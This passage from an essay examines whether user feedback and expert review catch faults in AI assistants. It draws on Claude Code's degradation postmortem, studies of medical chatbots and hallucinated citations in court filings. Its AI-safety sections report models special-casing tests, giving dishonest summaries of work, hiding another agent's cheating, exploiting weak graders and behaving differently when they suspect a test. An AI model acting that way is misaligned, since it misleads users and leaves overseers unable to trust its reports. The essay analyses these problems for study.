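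Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered her on GitHub and, as bcherny, on Hacker News. He thanked her for the analysis and said that a change that had hidden Claude's reasoning from the screen was "a UI-only change" with no effect on the reasoning itself. The postmortem does not list that change among the causes. When Axios asked about the wider complaints, Anthropic pointed to a post of 6 March in which Cherny had explained how to change the effort setting. That was a fair answer to complaints about the effort setting, but it did not help users whose sessions had lost their reasoning.

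Anthropic credits the fixes to people who reported problems through Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. If a user reports that Claude repeats its own edits after a long break, an engineer can test this by leaving a session idle for an hour. Even with such reports, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the deletion bug.

Anthropic found the problem with the instruction about shorter messages by removing lines from Claude's standing instructions one at a time and running a wider set of tests on each version. One test showed that the instruction lowered performance by 3%, and Anthropic removed it at once. Users had prompted the search, but a 3% drop is probably too small for any one user to have noticed on a single task.

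### What the users added, and what they missed

Users discovered the decline in Claude Code but not the special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because they could compare Claude Code with its earlier performance. They remembered how it had worked in February, and some, like Laurenzo's team, had logs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cased from the day it came out, so users had no change to report.

In 2026 Anthropic corrected the faults without changing the model. It restored a setting, repaired some code and deleted an instruction, and each fix took effect as soon as users had the new version. Anthropic could not remove special-casing this way because the model had learned it in training.

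Users were less reliable at identifying causes. Many suspected Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to save computing power for its next model, which Anthropic denied. Anthropic had lowered Claude's effort on purpose, as they guessed, but the deletion bug was an accident. Programmers can inspect the code Claude writes but not the servers and settings behind Claude, so in that respect they were lay users. One developer quoted by InfoQ (2026) wanted Anthropic to at least tell users whenever it changed Claude's standing instructions. The postmortem did not address other users' claim that Claude Code was handing more tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model.

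Their complaints also took time to have an effect. Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief of a software consultancy, told LeadDev that the postmortem appeared about seven weeks after the first change.

### Pressure from paying customers

By the time of the postmortem, Anthropic had commercial reasons to act. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 April that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's early responses. Customers such as AMD matter more than most because other companies notice what they write. Anthropic gave every subscriber a fresh usage allowance and promised wider tests and slower releases for changes that could make Claude less intelligent.

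It is hard to tell how much the pressure contributed. Anthropic restored the higher effort and fixed the deletion bug before Fortune (2026) covered the complaints on 14 April, so that article can't have prompted either change. Engineers who read a reproducible bug report may simply want to fix the bug. But Anthropic says it restored the higher effort after hearing from more customers, and that change reversed a choice they disliked rather than fixing a bug.

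Customers had also pushed for the lower effort by complaining about delays. Lower effort benefits the company too, because thinking uses computing power. Fortune linked the change to saving tokens, while Anthropic said it wanted to reduce delays. Users can't tell which motive was stronger, since both would lead to the same setting.

After users began to complain, Anthropic put notices in Claude Code telling them that they could raise the effort level, but most stayed on medium. They may have been content, or they may never have read the notices. If Anthropic had looked only at the settings and not at what users wrote, it could easily have concluded that they were happy with the change.

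Pressure also depends on customers disliking the output, and they don't always dislike what is bad for them, as with the flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. A programmer whose agent has quietly special-cased a function has no reason to cancel until the function fails.

### Will the pressure reach work that is hard to check?

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt draws mostly on his work with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to describe agents that stop early, claim to have finished and play down problems. He thinks companies will fix the easily noticed forms of this behavior fairly quickly, because they interfere with commercial uses and the companies' own research. He doubts that commercial incentives alone will fix the forms that are hard to measure, though he isn't sure.

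Greenblatt argues that if nobody can reliably grade a piece of work, training will reward work that looks good to the grader, and the model will get better at looking good. A company can avoid this where it has good ways of grading, which it will develop first for tasks that are both valuable and easy to verify. A model could then become reliable at software but remain misleading in, say, open-ended research, where experts disagree about what a good answer is. He allows for a better outcome, in which companies find general methods that make a model try honestly at everything. These would probably carry over to hard-to-check work, unless the model was deliberately hiding its aims.

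Two of his own experiences illustrate the difference. An agent ran a script to set up some new computers, the script reported errors, and the agent told him it was done. He found out about the errors when he tried to use the computers. In another project, several agents had worked on raising a score, and he asked a further agent to describe and merge their approaches. One approach was blatant cheating, but the merging agent did not point this out, and he wasted time on the merged version. The agent confirmed the cheating at once when he asked, but a user has to suspect something before asking.

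Both of Anthropic's cases fit the optimistic half of his view. Users noticed the decline in Claude Code, could measure it, and got it reversed within weeks. Special-casing was measurable too, and the rate the classifier detected dropped sharply with the next models. Neither case provides much evidence about the pessimistic half, because both concern code, which somebody can run.

The newest models offer mixed evidence. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's test found dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6, a large improvement in a fault that users often can't see from the summary itself. But peralice found that Fable 5.2 seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, though it cheated openly much less. Greenblatt would expect this pattern if companies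 correct what their tests can measure.

He also gave a 70% chance that the faults he described would be greatly reduced within a year, by April 2027, on tasks as demanding for future models as his were for Opus 4.6, and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. He thought it very likely that similar faults would persist in work that is very hard to check. He admits that his use is unusual, since he often leaves agents to work alone for long periods at the limit of their ability. Programmers who follow the agent's work closely will probably see fewer of these faults.

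### While people can still read the transcripts

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger argues that developers can correct a model as long as people can read the record of what it did and judge whether it behaved badly. They can then change the training, look at new records and try again. For this reason, he considers reward hacking fairly easy to fix. Correction becomes difficult when a model's work is too complex for people to follow, because developers no longer know which behaviour to correct. He thought models had not reached that point, though some records were so long that people needed another model's help to review them.

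Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a nearly ideal example of what Hubinger describes. The model wrote down that it was special-casing, anyone who read the transcript could confirm it, and later models did it less. The Claude Code case complicates his argument, because Anthropic's engineers could understand the deletion bug once they had found it, but at first they couldn't reproduce it.

Finding the transcript that shows a fault has become a large task. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed one set of transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident,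 from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found nothing else as serious. People can check any one of these transcripts, but they rely on a model to choose which ones they see.

Test transcripts may also be becoming a poorer guide to ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A judge model scored the transcripts, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the behaviour. A reviewer could read such a transcript correctly and still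 be wrong about what the model does for customers.

A commenter on Hubinger's post is more hopeful. They argue that alignment, the work of making models do what people intend, is easier than many expected because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. This works only if the failures are survivable, which the commenter expects because models improve gradually and no single new model will gain an overwhelming advantage. The commenter adds that each trustworthy model can help supervise the next.

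Hubinger agrees that a sudden takeover by one model is unlikely. He worries instead about a model that sabotages safety research. Developers will probably use such a model to help build its successor, and it could pass on its own aims without causing any visible failure.

Both of Anthropic's cases support the reply up to a point. Users lost time, money and patience, but the damage didn't last, and Anthropic learned from both faults. It reduced special-casing in the next models, and after the Claude Code complaints it changed how it tests and releases updates. The lessons were incomplete, since later models still cheated on roughly 40% of impossible tasks when nobody told them not to. Anthropic could also learn only from failures it knew about. The January 2026 break-in was survivable too, but Anthropic learned nothing from it until August.

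## Medical assistants judged by patients and by clinicians

The faults in Claude and Claude Code left traces that somebody could examine, such as a test file, a log or a reproducible bug. A patient who asks a chatbot about symptoms usually has only the reply. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a 2026 poll by the health-policy organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional. The chatbot's reply can therefore affect whether anyone with medical training examines the patient.

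### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people manage with medical help from LLMs. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, and revised each one until they agreed which of five responses, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might point to, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key.

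The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. For each of up to two scenarios, participants chose a response and named the conditions behind their choice. They got credit for naming at least one condition on the answer key.

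| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had, and they were also more likely to name the serious ones. The groups did about equally well at choosing a response. Chatbot users chose the right one less than 44.2% of the time, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models were also weaker at choosing a response than at naming conditions. Given the whole scenario, they chose the right response 56.3% of the time on average, so even a participant who followed a model's choice would often have been wrong.

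### Where the conversations went wrong

The models lost some of the right answers during the conversations, and participants missed about half of those that remained. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out why.

In 16 of the 30 conversations, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Doctors expect incomplete accounts and ask questions, because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

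The models also made mistakes unrelated to missing information. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In another, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. In the worst case, two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. A model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Comparing the two replies would have made the error obvious, but each participant saw only one.

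Participants then had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' key. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the key, so their lists were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions. When asked to justify a choice, one participant replied that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have deliberately held back a symptom and used it later to test the model's suggestion, which is about as close as a patient can get to testing a function on a new input. A few participants also steered the model away from a mistake.

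Thirty conversations are a small sample, and the participants were reading about an illness they did not have. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully or might panic.

The models are also old, since Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Current models would do better if given the whole scenario, but it is less clear that they would do better when members of the public use them. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes tests of newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, by researchers at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham. The models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but more than 80% of the time they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of possible causes that a doctor draws up early on. The researchers found that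 the models struggled when they had little information, as is usual at the start of a conversation with a patient.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) similarly argues that developers usually test models on cases that have already been put in order, while a real patient's first message may be vague, play down the problem or ask the wrong question. It proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan. When it appeared in August 2026, it still relied on Bean and colleagues' trial for evidence about patients, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with current models. A model that asked better questions could well recover much of what participants left out, and one that suggested fewer wrong conditions would leave people with an easier choice.

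### How lay readers rate medical answers

Participants in that trial had to extract an answer from a conversation, whereas other experiments gave people a finished answer to judge. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate. Across three experiments, the researchers then showed 300 lay participants a mixture of doctors' answers, AI answers that the physicians had rated highly and AI answers that they had doubted.

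In the second experiment, participants did not know who had written the answers. Every row of the table except the first shows average ratings out of 5.

| Lay participants' judgement | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trusted it | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
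| Found it complete and satisfying | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers, so they recognised at most 13% of them as faulty. They rated these answers about as highly as the doctors' and found them easier to understand. Participants may detect dangerous advice more often than this, because an answer counted as low-accuracy if most of the physicians replied "maybe", and many of these answers were probably incomplete rather than wrong. The doctors' answers were sometimes badly typed, which may explain part of the preference for the AI. Participants had to imagine being the patient and could not ask about the one answer they saw.

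*Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026) found something similar with more recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Five physicians, mostly still in specialist training, clearly separated the three models and rated ChatGPT the most accurate. Ten lay people rated all three favourably, with little difference between them. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete were harder for lay people to understand. For Gemini, though, lay people put more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate. The lay group was too small and young, with an average age of about 25, to settle the question, but a developer who saw only its ratings could not have told which model was best.

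### Why experience does not teach the patient

One might expect patients to learn from what happens next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people have headaches like the man's and that 90 of the headaches will pass without treatment. One chatbot asks no questions and tells all 100 that the cause is probably tension and they need not worry. As far as the patients can tell, it is right 90 times. Another chatbot asks questions first. It sends 30 people to a doctor, the ten who need treatment and 20 whose headaches would have passed, and reassures the other 70.

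| | Chatbot that reassures everyone | Chatbot that asks questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Headache passes, patient was reassured | 90 | 70 |
| Headache passes, patient was sent to a doctor | 0 | 20 |
| Patient needs treatment, was reassured | 10 | 0 |
| Patient needs treatment, was sent to a doctor | 0 | 10 |

If the 20 people with needless appointments feel the chatbot wasted their time, the careful chatbot has 80 satisfied users and the careless one has 90. If half of the 20 are glad to have had a check, the two chatbots tie. In both cases, user ratings would rank the careless chatbot at least as high as the careful one, and a company that trained a model on those ratings could be rewarding it for reassuring people.

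The ten patients whom the careless chatbot failed may not complain either. Most will find out weeks later that they needed treatment, and by then they may blame a worsening illness rather than bad advice. The doctor who finds the cause may never hear that a chatbot was involved. If a patient dies, the family may not know about the conversation.

Repeated use gives patients only limited help in judging a chatbot. Someone who has one such headache a year and asks the careless chatbot each time has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of seeing all of the first five pass, so after five years most of these users have only known it to be right. Patients also can't try different advice on the same headache, whereas the travel company's programmer can run the same function again on a different date.

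False reassurance is also harder to discover than a false alarm. If a chatbot sends a patient to a doctor needlessly, the doctor will probably say so, but a patient who is wrongly reassured stays at home and doesn't see a doctor who could correct the advice. This is largely why a diagnosis is a credence good.

Patients can be more loyal to worse care. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Penda telephoned patients eight days after a visit, and independent physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of visits. Of the patients who had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% had also sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. The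 researchers looked for this pattern only after the study, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, if Penda had treated lost patients as a sign of bad care, as a software company might treat cancelled subscriptions, it would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its prescribing.

### What patients can judge

Patients are good judges of whether a reply was clear and kind and made them feel heard. These things matter medically because people are unlikely to follow advice that confuses or offends them. Patients can also catch mistakes about their own lives. Anyone in Britain could have seen that an Australian emergency number was no use, and a patient who has just mentioned a penicillin allergy can object when the chatbot suggests penicillin. Someone who has had migraines for twenty years knows more about their usual course than someone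 with a first bad headache, and a person with diabetes can measure whether following advice about food affects their blood sugar.

But patient satisfaction is a poor measure of the quality of a diagnosis. The Nairobi clinics later took part in a randomised trial, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Half of the clinicians had an AI tool that checked their notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits gave the AI group better ratings for diagnoses, treatment plans and notes. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied, with a median score of 4. The patients never saw the tool, and it may have made little difference to their health, because treatment failed within 14 days for about 2% of patients in both groups.

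### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Doctors have the training that patients lack, but wrong advice still sways them. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The share fell less for very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly.

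Training in AI use doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the planted errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

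Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a model's own errors rather than planted ones, which may be easier or harder to spot. They built an assistant called CORA that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw CORA's answers with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

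In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (64.6%). Programmers in Kabir and colleagues' experiment recognised a similar share of ChatGPT's wrong answers (61%), although the physicians had the advantage of having already worked out the right answer.

Physicians' decisions were closely tied to whether they thought CORA's citations supported its answer. When they thought none of the sources supported a wrong answer, they kept the right one in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only eight of 23, so even experts can check citations and still end up wrong. After making a mistake, physicians accepted correct advice 76.9% of the time when a source seemed to support it and 34% of the time when none did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so physicians who already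 found CORA's answer plausible may have been more inclined to see support for it.

### How clinicians' feedback changed a tool in Nairobi

The tool in the Nairobi clinics, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o and checked clinical officers' notes for mistakes. Clinical officers provide most primary care in Kenya, and they train for three years and then work for a year under supervision. A green mark meant no concern, a yellow mark came with advice that was optional to read, and a red mark interrupted the clinician, who had to acknowledge it but could then ignore the advice.

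Penda collected feedback in surveys, online discussions and visits to every clinic. Clinicians complained of too many alerts, so Penda changed the tool's instructions so that it no longer prompted them for tests the clinics didn't have or details they didn't normally record. On the visits, Penda found that the tool was often too slow to be useful, and its engineers rewrote the software to reply in under three seconds on average. Clinicians could also rate each response. About 13% of ratings were negative in the first two weeks, and between 4% and 7% each week after that.

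These corrections all changed the software and instructions around the model, as did the 2026 fixes to Claude Code. The ratings probably reflect a real improvement, because the complaints were specific and Penda acted on them. But clinicians rated only 12.5% of responses, and complaints can also fall because clinicians see fewer unwelcome alerts, including correct ones. During testing, Penda had relaxed the rule about missing patient history because following the alerts, though reasonable, would have changed clinicians' habits too much.

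Ignored alerts were harder to interpret, because clinicians sometimes ignored good ones. At first, clinicians left problems unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, whether or not they could see the red alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts, found that most were good, and set out to change the clinicians' behaviour through coaching and by showing each of them how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20%. In the main period of the study, physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had it. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote it.

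In the randomised trial, clinicians' reactions were again a poor guide to the quality of the advice. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284 cases. A developer who treated every ignored alert as a fault would have removed mostly good advice.

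Penda could also trace harm in a way that the company behind a public chatbot usually can't. It phoned patients, let any member of staff report a safety concern, and kept the tool's output with the patient's record. Over ten weeks staff filed 12 reports, three of which led reviewers to things the tool had missed, such as a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

### Expert graders in place of expert users

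Developers can also bring doctors in before release. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a set of health conversations for which physicians wrote scoring criteria. A reply to the man with the headache might gain points for asking whether the pain came on suddenly, and lose them for stating that the cause is tension. A model checks each reply against the criteria, so the developer can reuse the physicians' work on every new model without relying on patients to notice mistakes. This resembles the hidden tests that researchers use on coding agents.

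Medical criteria are less reliable than software tests, however, because doctors disagree. For the first Nairobi study, OpenAI selected reviewers with the process it had used for HealthBench and trained them with agreed examples. Even so, two reviewers of the same visit gave scores within one point of each other on a five-point scale only 66% to 78% of the time. Their agreement on whether the clinician had made a significant error was 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reviewers can also be biased. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower than the doctors' answers, while physicians who did not know rated the two about the same.

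Models that grade in place of doctors have their own weaknesses. In the Nairobi study, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another, but it found a 21.5% fall in treatment errors, compared with the 12.7% that physicians found. Korom and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 may have rated the notes more favourably because another model had helped to shape them. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, whose own grading model came close to physicians' results, warns that such graders may favour their own output and be less reliable on questions of safety.

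Even perfect grading of a medical assistant's replies doesn't measure what patients do with them. Bean and colleagues scored their models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while participants using it scored below 20%. When they replaced the participants with a model that played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and its scores did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard. They therefore recommend that developers test medical assistants with real people before release. Researchers in such a trial know the right answers, so they can count the mistakes that participants don't notice.

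## Legal and financial assistants judged by clients and by lawyers

A tenant who asks a chatbot about her lease is about as badly placed to judge the reply as a man who asks about his headache. Her lawyer can often check it faster than a doctor could check a diagnosis, because statutes and judgments are published and the lawyer knows which ones to look up. A saver who asks for financial advice can look at each year's returns, but they are weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

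### How lay people rated ChatGPT's advice and a lawyer's

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with a total of 288 people living in the UK. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from a Reddit forum. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and a lawyer who specialised in the area each wrote a one-paragraph answer to every question. Each participant read nine answers by ChatGPT and nine by lawyers. In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

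| Experiment | Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

In both experiments, people who did not know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice, though by at most half a point. Among people who knew the source, the researchers found no reliable difference.

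In the third experiment, 110 other people guessed who had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would have picked out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

Schneiders and colleagues measured participants' willingness to act on advice but did not check whether any of it was right, so the participants may have preferred the better advice. But some of the answers conflict. In one question, the council has rejected a homeowner's planned metal fence and insists on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain rules, which limit its height but not its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right and neither exception applies, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT gave up the metal fence unnecessarily. They would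 probably never find out, because the council would not object to the timber one.

Another question concerned a ticket issued under "the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated that name and said the offence was causing an unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which makes it an offence to break a traffic order on a particular road, and stated the maximum fine. A reader without legal training has little basis for choosing between the two explanations.

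The researchers don't know why people preferred ChatGPT's answers. Those answers were shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, but scored as harder to read on a standard readability formula, and participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. The comparison may also be unfair to the lawyers, who rarely advise a client in one paragraph and usually hedge more than a chatbot.

### People with real disputes

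The legal charity JUSTICE surveyed 1,428 people who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years. Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* reports that a sixth of them had used a chatbot, but only 6% had used nothing else. Most chatbot users therefore had another source that might have exposed a mistake.

Some clients asked the chatbot for a second opinion on whether their solicitor's conduct was reasonable or might justify a complaint. One person thought it "very unprofessional" that her solicitor had used Google Maps to verify the height of a building. It may have been, but a client who doesn't know enough to judge the solicitor's method can't judge the chatbot's opinion of it.

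Legal advice can also be accurate and still leave out what the client most needs to hear, and a client can't object to the omission of an option she doesn't know about. In *AI as a Legal Advisor* (Evans, 2026), a student at the University of Sussex's law clinic describes a client who had evidently used AI to research a complicated point of family law. The client knew she had a right to go to court and was set on doing so. When the clinic asked about mediation, she said she had not considered it. The clinic's supervising solicitor said that most solicitors advise clients to settle if they can and to treat court as a last resort. This is only one client, and she might have been just as determined without AI.

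Mistakes in a court document may come to light months after the user wrote it, when the other side or the judge responds. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied people who represent themselves, using about 2.8 million filings in American federal civil courts. Since AI tools became widely available, 13.9% of complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) have shown signs of AI drafting, after allowing for false alarms and leaving out complaints on standard forms. These complaints cited more legal authorities than others, but courts were more likely to dismiss them, and Cohen-Sasson found no evidence that they won more often.

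The AI may have helped people bring weak cases they would otherwise have dropped, so the dismissals don't prove that it wrote bad complaints. It may also have made some complaints clearer. But users get little chance to learn from the result. AI-flagged complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers, who may never file another. Someone who loses may also blame the judge or the law rather than the chatbot.

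According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), there appears to be no research on whether people who represent themselves can assess AI-written legal text. In New York, they still take on a lawyer's duty when they sign a filing, because their signature certifies that they have reviewed it.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support an argument by citing earlier judgments, each with a reference that readers can use to find the text. Language models sometimes cite judgments that do not exist. A lawyer can catch one in a minute or two by typing the reference into a legal database, but invented cases keep reaching the courts.

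Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches lawyers to analyse data, maintains a worldwide record of rulings about filings that contain AI hallucinations. It held about 712 rulings in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he does not think the total is large, all things considered.

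He may be right about the models, but the improvement has not been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), researchers at Princeton University gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the reference belonged to a different case. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

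If each of the ten citations in a document independently has a 6.57% chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is about 49%. At the rate of the best GPT-4o version, it is about 12%. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, so a lawyer has more to check and is less likely to notice an error from memory.

Most people who cite invented cases in legal filings may not be lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a collection of British examples, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), he provisionally classes 64% of them as involving people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, and 18% as involving lawyers acting for others. Some entries are only suspected cases of AI use. The figures can't show which group makes mistakes more often, because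 nobody knows how many documents each group prepared with AI.

### A prosecutor's imaginary case

In April 2024 police in England arrested a boy over something he allegedly did when he was 11. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, decided in October 2025 to charge him, and in February 2026 his solicitors asked it to review the decision. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) describes what happened next.

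On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue and wrote a record of her reasons, which referred three times to a judgment called *R v J*. Six days later the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision. On 7 October the CPS sent the record to the boy's lawyers, who discovered that no such judgment existed. The Guardian understood that the citation had come from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

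The High Court heard the boy's challenge on 20 October. Its two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome. The reference had stood for more than five months in a document about whether to prosecute a child. The prosecutor could have looked it up before relying on it, as could the Chief Crown Prosecutor before confirming the decision. The boy's lawyers caught the error after they received the record.

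Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026) notes that the CPS had done this before. Its written opposition to an extradition appeal relied on two invented cases. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) reports that a junior barrister then copied them into another document, and that nobody spotted them when the court was deciding whether to let the appeals proceed. The errors were found before the main hearing. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the CPS told the judge AI may have been the immediate source, but the "operative cause" was a human failure to verify the cases.

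### Who finds the invented cases

In recorded cases, the other side or the court usually finds the error. Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, analysed 114 American cases from Charlotin's record in which opposing lawyers or the court had identified inaccuracies in a lawyer's filing. This is partly because a lawyer who looks up an invented case and deletes it leaves no ruling behind. For the same reason, the record can't show what share of invented cases lawyers catch in their own drafts, though it may be most of them.

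Opposing lawyers have the training and databases to check citations, and a reason to do so, since an invented case in the other side's argument helps their client. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in New York, they found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with made-up quotations. The lawyer responsible still failed to check citations afterwards, according to the New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage*. Courts sometimes make the lawyer at fault pay for the checking. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations.

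No opposing party reads the advice a chatbot gives a tenant about her lease. If she decides not to claim her deposit because the chatbot cited a court ruling that doesn't exist, the landlord has no reason to correct her.

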